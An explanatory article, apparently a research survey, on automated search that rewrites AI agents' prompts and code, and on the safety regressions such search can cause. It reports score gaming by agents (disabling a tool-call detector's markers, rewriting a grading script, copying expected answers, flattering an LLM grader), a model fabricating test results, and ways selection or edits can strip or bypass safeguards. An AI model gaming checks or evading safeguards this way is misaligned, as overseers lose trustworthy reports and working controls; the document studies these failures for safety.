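# Automated modification of AI agents' code and prompts, and the safety review each change needs

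## How automated search rewrites an agent's code and prompts

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act: the instructions it receives, the tools it can call, and the program that controls when to call the model again and when to stop. At first, engineers wrote this software by hand and adjusted it themselves when the agent failed. In the past few years, researchers have automated part of that work. A search program proposes a change to the agent's prompts or code, runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, scores the result, and keeps the versions that do well. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

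Automated search can raise an agent's task scores substantially. It can also change how the agent responds to a dangerous request or an instruction planted in a web page, because that behaviour depends partly on the software around the model. The score used to guide the search usually doesn't measure this behaviour, so anyone running a search has to decide what to retest after each change and which earlier version to compare it with.

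### What a scaffold contains

The language model inside an agent is its *base model*. The *scaffold* is everything around the base model: prompts, tools, control code, checks and memory. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" in this sense and notes that others call it a harness, which is now the more common name.

One task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, shows how a scaffold affects a model's behavior. The agent has to count the tokens in part of a dataset and write the number to a file. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the task to the model MiniMax M2.5 in a deliberately minimal scaffold, with a prompt of a few sentences, tools for handling files, and a shell. The prompt opened with an instruction to look over the workspace and find the smallest relevant place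 to edit. The model explored the dataset at length and stopped without writing the file.

An automated search then edited the scaffold. The new opening instruction was to work out which output file the task requires and create a first version of it early. The original control code had a rule for interrupting long runs, but it was off. In the edited code, once a run passes 50 tool messages, the program inserts a note telling the model to stop repeating itself, sum up its evidence and take the smallest remaining step. Under the edited scaffold, the same model found the right part of the dataset, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back. This pair of runs was chosen as an illustration and proves little by itself, but over the 64 tasks in the experiment, the model's pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

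An edit to a tool instead changes which actions the model can take. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a search system from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), started from an agent whose editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file. To correct one line in a thousand-line file, the model had to write out all thousand lines again, and any copying mistake altered code unrelated to the task. The search later produced a tool that can display a range of lines and replace a single passage of text.

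Together, such choices have a large effect. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in ten scaffolds, ranging from 58.0% to 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top score from the published code. Without it, the highest score is 76.4%, which still leaves a gap of 18 points between agents with identical weights.

*Self-Harness* defines the harness to include permission policies and verification rules as well as prompts and tools. A search with access to the whole harness may therefore be able to edit the code that limits what the agent can do.

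### The search loop, step by step

The DGM takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for real agents, so the DGM instead tests each change by running the new agent on a coding benchmark and checking its score.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked collection of real problems reported on GitHub for Python projects. The agent receives a code repository and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it never sees. A run starts with a single agent, here built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and goes through the following loop 80 times, producing one new agent each time.

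**Choosing a parent.** The DGM keeps an archive of working versions and draws the next *parent*, the version to modify, at random from it. The draw favours versions that score well and have few working descendants so far. For a version with score $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) and $n$ *children* that can still edit code, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and the chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Take an archive of three. Version A scores 0.5 and has four children, B scores 0.4 and has none, C scores 0.2 and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the DGM would pick B about 65% of the time, A 24% and C 11%. Only a version with a perfect score drops out of the draw.

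In the diagnosis step, OpenAI's o1 examines a task that the parent failed. The paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but the implementation uses o1 as a separate model. It receives the parent's source code, the log of the failed attempt, the proposed fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It must then propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, phrased as a GitHub issue. Because o1 sees the private tests, its proposal could put the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and report no sign of this.

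The parent agent receives the issue as an ordinary programming task, except that it edits its own repository. The edited version is the child. A *lineage* is the chain of parents from the original agent to a given version.

**Scoring.** Running an agent on the whole benchmark is expensive, so the DGM scores each child agent in stages. The child first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. It goes on to 200 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive.

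**Keeping or discarding.** A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half (51.3%) of the agents that the DGM generated on SWE-bench had working editing functions. Sakana AI's own account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, reports that the path to the best agent included versions that scored worse than their parents. An edit made in a mediocre version can therefore end up in the agent that people eventually use.

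After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Besides the finer editing tool, the search had added a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose among them. Comparison runs suggest that the loop contributed to the gain. When the original agent made all the modifications, so that improvements could not feed into later edits, the result was 39.0%. When the search kept no archive and built each new version on the latest working one, the result was 23.0%.

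It is harder to say how much of the rise would carry over to new work, because the SWE-bench figures come from the *search set*, the tasks whose scores guide the search. A *held-out set* consists of tasks used by neither the *proposer* (the model or agent that writes the changes) nor the selection step. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the DGM used 50 tasks for the search, and the score on those tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, most of which the search did not use, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so a good part of the final difference probably comes from selecting for those 50 tasks.

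Transfer to other base models was uneven as well. The scaffold that the search built on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold it built on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the same Claude model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The paper presents these results as evidence of general improvement. They also show that the effect of a scaffold edit depends on the base model, so a test result from one model may not hold for another.

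The DGM could not change the base model's weights, the way the archive was maintained or the rule for choosing parents. The diagnosis step was also fixed, since people had written its instructions and the DGM could not edit them. Nor could the DGM change the benchmark tasks and their tests, which came from outside the system.

All these scores are from 2025, on a model that later systems no longer use. Systems from 2026 keep the loop's outline but change what proposes the edits, how much of the past record the proposer can read, what it may edit, and how strictly the loop filters the results.

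### Families of search systems

The parts of an agent that a search is allowed to edit limit the damage it can do, so it is useful to sort these systems by which parts they can edit.

Prompt optimisers change only prompt text. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser that has a language model analyse trial runs in writing and draw general rules from them for the next prompt. It reports outperforming MIPROv2, previously the leading prompt optimiser, by over 10%. It also reports outperforming a reinforcement learning method that updates the model itself by an average of 6% across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Changing the prompt can evidently alter behaviour about as much as some forms of training do.

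*Workflow search* changes how an agent's steps fit together. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), one fixed agent writes other agents in code, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results for the next attempt. AFlow searches over workflows, which are arrangements of model calls that pass their results to one another. In both, the designer is separate from what it designs, so improving the designs does not improve the designer.

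*Self-editing agents* close that gap. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) appeared at about the same time as the DGM and also solves programming tasks and rewrites its own code. SICA builds on its best version so far, whereas the DGM can return to any version in its archive. When the DGM's developers imitated SICA's strategy in their own system, that system scored 39.7% on SWE-bench.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the DGM's fixed diagnosis step. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that writes modifications, and the meta agent can also rewrite itself. When run on two problems, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing reward functions for a simulated robot, the system added a log of past performance and a memory of what had worked. These additions also helped on a new problem, grading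 olympiad mathematics. The best task agents that the evolved meta agents generated there reached a median accuracy of 0.63, while the original meta agent's best stayed at 0.0. Part of that gap is trivial, since the starting task agent scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format. On Polyglot, the system did about as well as the DGM, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark.

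Even here, the evaluator (the code and tests that turn a run into a score), the task data, the base model and the number of rounds stay fixed. Parent selection is also fixed, except in one side experiment. Zhang and colleagues say they keep these parts fixed partly for safety and to prevent evaluation gaming.

The *scaffold optimisers* of 2026 edit the scaffold as a whole. Meta-Harness uses a separate coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, as its proposer. The proposer can open the source code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. In a text classification experiment, candidates had a median accuracy of 50.0% when the proposer saw the full records and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. *HERO* (2026), which ran Meta-Harness as a comparison method on four other benchmarks, describes its search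 space as prompts, memory, control flow over several model calls, and self-verification.

In the Meta-Harness experiments on classification and mathematics, Lee and colleagues held out the test tasks until the end. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they used the same 89 tasks for the search and the reported results, arguing that the benchmark was too small and costly to split. They looked for overfitting by inspecting the code and searching it for text copied from the tasks.

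Self-Harness works without an outside proposer. The base model studies its own failures, sorted by cause, and suggests small edits to declared settings in one definition file. The pass rate rose for all three base models on all three benchmarks, by up to 40.6 percentage points. The paper reports results on a split it calls held-out. The proposer never sees run records from that split, but the loop uses scores on it to accept or reject edits, so the split belongs to the search set in the sense used above. In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of double use because adaptation to the evaluator can be mistaken for general progress when related tasks are used to build, select and report a change.

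| System | What the search may edit | Score it follows | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, MIPROv2 | Prompt text | Task score; GEPA adds written reflection on trial runs | Base model, tools, control code |
| ADAS, AFlow | The design or workflow of a separate task agent | Task score | Base model; in ADAS, also the designing agent |
| SICA | The agent's own code | Coding benchmark | Base model |
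| DGM | The agent's own prompts, tools and workflow | Share of SWE-bench or Polyglot tasks solved | Base model, diagnosis step, archive, parent selection, benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The task-solving code and the code that writes modifications | Average score across the chosen problems | Base model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, parent selection |
| Meta-Harness | A Python program for prompts, retrieval, memory and control flow | Search-set score, optionally weighed against prompt length | Base model, and files on a list the proposer may not modify |
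| Self-Harness | Declared settings in one definition file | Tasks passed on two splits | Base model, evaluator, tasks, budget |

This group excludes two related kinds of system. Some searches improve a program that the agent is writing, such as a faster algorithm, and leave the agent unchanged. Others also train the base model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains the base model and lets it repair the evaluation code during training, whereas every system in the table keeps both fixed.

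### Safety regressions, task regressions and score gaming

In software engineering, a regression is something that worked before a change and works less well after it. An agent has a *task regression* when the child solves fewer tasks than its parent. Search loops detect many of these because they measure task performance, but they can miss a loss on work outside the search set.

A *safety regression* is a safety-relevant behaviour that is worse in the changed agent than in the version it is compared with. One edit from the Self-Harness experiments shows how a regression could arise. For the model Qwen3.5, the search added an instruction to create any missing required file within one or two steps instead of continuing to explore. This and three other edits raised the pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 18.0% to 36.7%. If the missing file were a record of somebody's approval, an agent that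 used to stop and report the gap might now write the approval itself. Nobody has shown that this agent would do so, but the edit was scored by its pass rate on terminal tasks, which doesn't measure this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues say that changes with higher stakes would need stronger checks than a pass rate that does not fall.

Detecting a safety regression requires taking the same measurement on two versions of the agent. A common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful or adversarial test cases in which the agent does the unsafe thing. If the parent obeys planted instructions in 5 of 100 cases and the child obeys them in 20, the child has regressed, even if it solves more tasks than any earlier version. The result also depends on which version the child is compared with. If the original agent obeyed in 25 cases, the child has improved on the original but regressed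 from its parent.

*Score gaming*, also called reward hacking, means raising the measured score without doing the task better. In a DGM side experiment on invented tool use, some versions removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect the fault. Gaming differs from a safety regression, which can occur in an agent that still writes correct patches but has begun to copy passwords into its logs. An agent that memorises a test's expected output has gamed its score but may be no more dangerous than before. The two overlap when the gaming is itself a safety matter, for instance when a child fabricates test results more often than its parent did. Fresh tasks and a close reading of the agent's output can expose gaming in a single version, but detecting a safety regression requires running the same safety test on both parent and child.

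## Theory: why selecting for a score changes behaviour the score omits

### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (*Gödel Machines*, 2003) is a computer whose starting program has one part that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, formal statements about the hardware, the starting code, the environment and a *utility function* $u$. The utility function gives a number for the machine's expected future performance, such as its expected total reward.

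The proof searcher looks for a piece of replacement code together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the present program}).$$

The machine runs the replacement only if it finds such a proof. Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. It also has to account for all later rewrites, since they are part of what the machine does after the switch. Schmidhuber also gives a weaker version, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, which lets the machine switch once it has proved that switching will not make things worse.

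The machine may change any part of its program, including deleting its proof searcher. It may also replace its utility function $u$ if the new one is provably better according to $u$. The guarantee holds only for $u$ and only if the axioms are consistent. A proof therefore doesn't protect behaviour that $u$ leaves out.

The Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some are unprovable in principle, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and others would take too long to prove. The problem is worse for agents built on language models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool's effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool tuned for one setup may hinder an agent in another. Schmidhuber's earlier practical systems relied on measurement, as the DGM does. His success-story algorithm periodically undid self-modifications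 that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

The switch from proof to testing gave up much of the assurance that a proof would provide. A proof would cover the whole program and all its later rewrites in every situation the axioms describe, whereas a benchmark score covers one child agent on a sample of tasks. Statistical tests can recover part of the lost assurance, but only for behaviour that somebody measures. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that selection on benchmark scores tends to gradually weaken safeguards.

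### Safeguards that cost points

Suppose an agent has a filter that inspects its tool calls and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The filter stops most attacks, but it also wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate calls. Without it, the agent would solve 50% of the search tasks. Each success depends on one call that the filter inspects, and the task fails if that call is blocked. The filter therefore turns 2% of the successes into failures, and the agent scores 49%. The search set contains no attacks, so blocking attacks can't raise the score. A child without the filter scores one point higher on average.

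Nobody in this invented example wants a less safe agent. The proposer may have read the log of a failed run, found a blocked call and removed the code that blocked it. The logs are a biased record for judging the filter, because they show its mistakes and none of its successes.

A one-point advantage is small compared with the noise in a typical search. If each child attempts 60 tasks, the child without the filter would outscore an otherwise identical sibling in only about 54% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. With 10,000 tasks, it would win about 92% of comparisons. Measuring task performance more precisely therefore makes selection more likely to favour removing the filter. Selection would remove a safeguard sooner if it lowered the score more. For example, if the benchmark has nobody to answer requests for human approval, an agent fails a task each time it stops to ask.

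Lin and colleagues make this argument about a wide range of protective tools, including input validation, permission checks and rollback support. These tools add delay and complexity or restrict what an agent can do, so selection favours faster and less guarded alternatives unless the score includes safety. They conclude that selection will progressively remove all safety tooling, but their argument does not support so broad a claim. A tool will be removed this way only if the proposer suggests removing it, the gain is detectable despite noise in the score, and the tool does not help with the scored tasks in some other way. Their experiments do not test the claim either. They planted 40 attack payloads in two agent frameworks and found that all 40 persisted through the self-modification pathway of one of them. This result concerns deliberate attacks and does not show what happens under ordinary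 selection.

Small losses can also add up. Lin and colleagues calculate that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation leads to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). A check that compares each child with its parent and tolerates a 2% loss would pass every step, but a comparison with the ancestor ten generations back would show a loss of nearly 10%. The calculation assumes that every generation loses another 1%, which may not be true of real edits. The generations must also belong to a single lineage, and a search that branches from an archive produces lineages with fewer generations than the search has rounds.

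*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes selection using an estimate of how useful a change is and a separate condition that sets out the safety and authorisation evidence required before the change takes effect. A designer can protect the filter by adding attacks to the scored tasks or by rejecting any child that fails a separate attack test. If the designer does neither, the filter counts only against a child that keeps it.

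### The best of many noisy scores

Every benchmark score contains some luck, and a search that keeps the best of many scores tends to select lucky ones. Suppose a search produces 80 children that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 40%, and tries each on 60 tasks. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.063,$$

or 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best child should therefore score about $40 + 2.43 \times 6.3 \approx 55\%$. The search would report a gain of 15 points although no child is better than any other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this bias by its usual name in statistics, the *winner's curse*.

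The numbers resemble the DGM's 80 rounds and its first 60 test tasks, but noise of this size can't explain a rise as large as the DGM's. The example also assumes that the children's errors are independent. In practice, the children attempt the same tasks and are often rewrites of the same parent, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If half the variance in each score came from errors that all 80 children share, the expected top score would be about 51%.

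In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found a split of roughly that size. In their experiments, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Errors specific to one version made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in its measured gain.

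A pre-registered study also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items per task to see how much of the reported progress was real. The final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. After the loop first rewrote a one-sentence starting instruction, only 4% to 39% of the new versions it proposed improved on the current one, depending on the setting.

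A loop can therefore make an agent worse while reporting steady progress. Suppose every proposed edit lowers true accuracy by one point, and the standard error of a measured gain is four points. A single candidate would still look like an improvement 40% of the time. The best of four independent candidates would look like one 87% of the time, and the agent would lose nearly a point per round. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this for loops that draw fresh test items in every generation.

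Most loops score every version on the same items. A version accepted because of a lucky score is then hard to beat, so the loop tends to reject later edits, good and bad. Hu and Tang saw held-out accuracy decline in some exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones. There is thus good evidence that the measured gain is overstated, at least for prompts and small models, while a steady decline in held-out accuracy remains a possibility.

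An edit that was kept because it scored well by luck still has side effects on behaviour outside the score. If the edit that made the agent less cautious did not help with the task, the agent lost caution without any benefit. A reviewer who weighs the reported gain against a safety loss would also be using an inflated figure.

Adding a safety test to the selection criteria does not remove the problem, because the best safety result can also be due to luck. If 80 independent children all obey planted instructions 10% of the time, and each is tested on 50 cases, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of them obeys no more than once. If the search picks that child, its measured attack success rate will be 2% or less, but its true rate will still be 10%, so the chosen child needs a second test on fresh cases.

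### When the search can edit its own modifier

A hyperagent can rewrite the code that writes its modifications. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, explains that a fixed modifier limits what the search can achieve, and that adding a second modifier to improve the first only moves the limit to the second.

Lin and colleagues write one step of such a system as

$$W_{t+1} = A_t(W_t, \phi_t, r_t),$$

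where $W_t$ is the agent's design at step $t$, $\phi_t$ is its score, $r_t$ is the raw feedback, and $A_t$ is the procedure that makes the modification. When the procedure is editable, $A_t$ is itself part of $W_t$, so any safety check stored inside it is code that the next step can rewrite. They call this the *optimizer-optimizee collapse*.

A modifier might have a rule that it must run 100 security tests on every child and discard those that fail. The rule uses computing time and removes some children that would have scored well. A version without the rule can produce more candidates on the same budget, and some of them will probably score higher. Once the best lineage descends from that version, none of its later members has the rule. Nothing inside the modifier then checks later edits for harm, whereas losing the tool filter opened the agent to one kind of attack.

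Selection acts less directly on a modifier than on a filter. The loop scores tasks, so selection favours a change to the modifier only through its effect on descendants' scores, which can take several rounds to appear. Lin and colleagues classify the DGM as a system whose modification procedure is itself a target of the search, but in both the DGM and the main hyperagent experiments, the search could not change how parents were selected. The argument applies to any checks in the part that the search can edit.

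Like *Self-Harness*, *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts validators and permission boundaries as parts of the harness, so the editable part may contain more checks than a designer expects. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) goes further and treats the layer that decides which edits to accept as part of the modifiable agent.

Lin and colleagues recommend placing critical constraints where the search cannot change them, much as computer hardware protects areas of memory from ordinary programs. The search then cannot delete a check, but it can still make the check ineffective. For example, if a protected filter inspects calls to an email tool and the search writes a script that sends mail from the command line, the filter does not inspect that mail.

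### Edits that interact

The email script also shows why reviewing edits one at a time can fail. Suppose a search adds a tool in round 10 that reads any file on the machine, and another in round 30 that sends messages. Neither tool alone lets the agent leak a password, but once it has both, a planted instruction can make it read the password file and send the password to a stranger. Lin and colleagues use a similar pair of tools as their example of harmless capabilities that combine into a harmful one.

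A reviewer who tried the messaging tool in the original agent would find nothing wrong. Testing the complete child from round 30 could expose the leak if a test case needs both tools. The same problem arises when a developer merges useful edits from two lineages that have each passed their own tests, since no earlier version contained both sets of edits.

Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impossible. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting the order of use or the prompts that control them. We can conclude from this argument that harmful combinations can exist, but not how common they are. Interactions can also help, as when a new permission check makes an earlier file tool safe.

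### When safety and task success rise together

All these arguments allow for an agent that becomes safer as its score rises. An edit that makes an agent reread the user's request before acting may help it both finish the task and ignore an instruction planted in a web page. Checking a file path before deleting anything prevents both failed tasks and lost data. Chen and colleagues present unsafe drift as a possible mechanism and say explicitly that they are not claiming usefulness and safety must conflict.

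Animal breeders face the same question when they select for one trait and want to know what will happen to another. Let $S$ be the change in the share of safety tests an edited agent passes. If safety changes are linearly related to true task gains, the expected change in a selected child is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \mu_S + \beta R.$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average safety change over all proposed edits, $R$ is the selected child's true task advantage over the average candidate, and $\beta$ is the average change in safety per extra point of task gain. The edits described in the costly-filter argument make $\beta$ negative. If $\beta$ is positive, stronger selection improves safety.

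A positive correlation helps little when the search mostly selects children for lucky scores, because the expected change in safety is then close to that of the average edit. Suppose the average edit lowers safety by 0.5 points and $\beta$ is 0.3. A selected child with a true advantage of four points would gain 0.7 points of safety. If most of its measured advantage was luck and the true advantage was one point, it would lose 0.2. In Hu and Tang's tests with 16 items, the winner's true advantage over its generation was between 1% and 51% of the measured one.

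The sign of $\beta$ may also differ between safety behaviours and between stages of a search. More careful reading by the agent could reduce accidental damage, while better tool use could help it complete a harmful request. Whether security and functionality rise together in a given system has to be measured.

Comparing the original agent with the final one can't show whether selection changed the agent's behaviour, because the proposed edits also contribute to the difference. Chen and colleagues argue that a sequence of change records must include information about selection to show whether local choices add up to drift. A search on harmless tasks would settle the question if researchers ran the same hidden safety tests on every child agent, including those the search rejects. In an archive system such as the DGM, they would compare the versions that became parents with those that did not.

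Suppose the parents obey planted instructions in 10% of cases. If their rejected children average 10% and the kept children 16%, selection favours less safe agents. If both groups average 16%, the proposer's edits cause the harm and selection makes no difference. If the rejected children average 16% and the kept ones 8%, selection improves safety. When a kept child has lost a filter, researchers can restore it and measure the task score and attack success rate again. If the score drops by about a point and the attack success rate returns to the parent's level, the missing filter explains both changes.

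## What the records of search runs show

Most search systems save the code, scores and logs of the versions they produce. Researchers have checked some of these records for edits that raised a score without improving the agent, or that broke the developers' rules. One of the most detailed cases comes from the DGM.

### How a DGM version disabled a detector

The case began with a fault in the base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). When its context grew very long, the model sometimes stopped calling tools and wrote made-up tool calls and results as plain text. Zhang and colleagues print an example from a task on Django, a Python web framework. Without running anything, the model wrote that it had run six tests and all had passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained that this speed was normal because the tests only imitated the database program. Such passages stay in the agent's context, and Sakana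 AI reports that the agent later took the invented results as proof that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues then used the DGM to try to remove this fault from its own agents. They replaced the coding score with a score for real tool use and tested each version on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, a version could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool calls. A version with a clean log could earn up to one more point for using a tool in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

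The detector relied on special markers. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its control code wrote these markers into the log beside the tool's name, input and result. If the same markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model had imitated a tool call. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, so the search could edit it, although the agents were instructed to leave the markers alone.

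Two versions stood out after 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67 without gaming. Earlier modifications in its lineage improved the logging of tool calls, then introduced several attempted remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem of invented tool calls. The second modification had removed the markers that the detector used to recognise them.

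The search left a protected check in place but made it ineffective through an edit that looks like routine tidying. The old code stored the name, input and result of a tool call as three marked entries, and the new code stores them in one structured record. A reviewer who did not know what the markers were for would have had little reason to object.

Sakana AI reports that the DGM removed the markers in some cases and solved the problem properly in many others. It says the gaming was found because the saved lineage records every change. One experiment on three tasks is too little to estimate how often such gaming happens in searches. But selecting on score alone would favor version 114 over the version that had actually reduced the fault.

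### A perfect security score

In the DGM case, an edit disabled the measurement, but a search can also reach a perfect score while the measurement works as designed. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold search that pursues two scores at once, one for working code and one for secure code. An appendix reports a variant of the search that went wrong.

The tasks came from SecRepoBench, where an agent writes a missing piece of code in a real repository. The code counts as functional if it passes unit tests, and as secure if known exploits fail against it. In this variant, the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any child whose functional pass rate did not fall. The original agent produced code that was both functional and secure on 14 of the 30 search tasks (46.7%). The search ended with an agent that scored 100% on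 both functionality and security.

Yu and colleagues read the winning agent's runs and found that its code was not secure. They state that none of the measured security transferred to new tasks, but their account of the case includes no score on held-out tasks.

The agent had not tampered with the grader. It ran in an isolated container without network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. The grader did run real exploits, but a known exploit tests only one way of attacking a program, and code can block that attack while leaving the underlying flaw open to others. The acceptance rule did not use the security score, so the rise in security probably came from what the proposer learned from the error messages. Yu and colleagues conclude that every acceptance rule, including their own, needs a check on held-out safety tasks.

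A milder form of the same problem appeared when they ran the DGM on this benchmark with functionality and security combined in one score. Several children had the typical bugs of the search tasks written into their code:

- One assumed that every task involved reading past the end of a buffer while decoding UTF-8 text.
- Another had a series of fixes that only made sense if the program wrote past the end of a buffer.
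- A third assumed that the program had allocated slightly too little memory for a particular text format.

Each guess was right often enough on the search tasks for the loop to accept the child. The DGM's 20-point gain in security disappeared on held-out tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash. Yu and colleagues blame the hardcoded guesses. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from reading the code, and they developed a competing system.

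In another search, the container and the file restoration were switched off. The agent immediately changed the grading script, and the run then reported 100% on every measure. Write protection prevents this kind of cheating, but the protected variant still got a perfect score.

An impossible test case can expose an agent that copies answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving loops in which some agents found the expected answers and repeated them word for word, scoring 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tests. The developers noticed because the agents had also passed a case that was accidentally impossible to pass honestly. With the same instructions, agents scored 68.1% in a cleaned sandbox without tools. The 32-point difference may overstate the effect of copying, since an honest agent might have used the missing tools.

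The same paper describes a loop in which a language model graded the agents' explanations. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a set phrase full of the grader's preferred terms. The score rose, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent did not use a tool or break a rule.

### An audit of whole runs

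People usually don't recheck a gain of a few points the way they would a perfect score. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) therefore had a language model read the recorded changes from the main runs of five systems. Four are the ADAS, AFlow, DGM and Hyperagents systems described earlier. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that does not evolve its own scaffold. Wang and colleagues included it as a boundary case because its agents edit their task files and shared settings.

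They use the term *harness tampering* for an edit that breaks a condition the search loop's integrity depends on. Each finding gets one label for the role of the affected code and another for the obligation that the edit breaks. The roles are execution (running a version), evaluation (turning its output into a score), selection, recording, and propagation (passing results and memory to later rounds). The table below lists the seven obligations with invented examples.

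| Obligation | What has to hold | Invented example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it | A speed test times an empty function |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the result or event it stands for | The program saves an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the result |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its governing procedure | The agent retries failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt |
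| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within the permitted boundary | The agent opens a file of held-out answers |
| Protected artifacts and state | A protected object keeps its contents | An edit overwrites a test file |
| Provenance | Each item points to the right version, run and source | A child's log contains its parent's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | An average leaves out the tasks that crashed |

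An auditor assigns these labels by comparing the code before and after a change. The definitions do not mention what the model intended or whether the edit helped the new version.

Real edits have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues tested the auditors on planted edits. They had GPT 5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each of a set of recorded changes from three of the systems. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. This made it hard for an auditor to succeed just by recognising the style of the inserted code.

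The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4% of the time when asked whether particular lines were tampering. Random guessing scored about 50%. Finding the lines without help was harder, and the eight models that received only a prompt found between 24.8% and 86.7% of the planted faults. GPT 5.6 Sol found the most, but it also wrongly flagged 9.3% of the planted benign edits. For the real runs, Wang and colleagues used GPT 5.6 Luna, which cost about 3% as much as Sol. Luna found 74.9% of the faults and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign edits.

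Luna flagged changes in all five systems:

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agent | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No traceable lineage | Execution (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Execution (41%) |
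| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

The role labels describe what a piece of code does, whichever component contains it. The evaluation figure for HyperAgents could therefore include code that an agent wrote to judge its own drafts, even though the system could not edit its official evaluator.

The breakdown by role is less certain than the overall counts. Luna found 74.9% of the planted faults. It found the edit and named the right obligation in 46.0% of cases, and found the edit and named the right role in only 40.2%, so it apparently got the role wrong for almost half of the faults it found. The percentages in the last column are therefore rough.

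### How many of the flags are real

An iteration counts as tampered if Luna flags anything in it, and one iteration can contain many edits. Suppose it contains ten benign edits and no faults. If Luna wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3%, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-(1-0.063)^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

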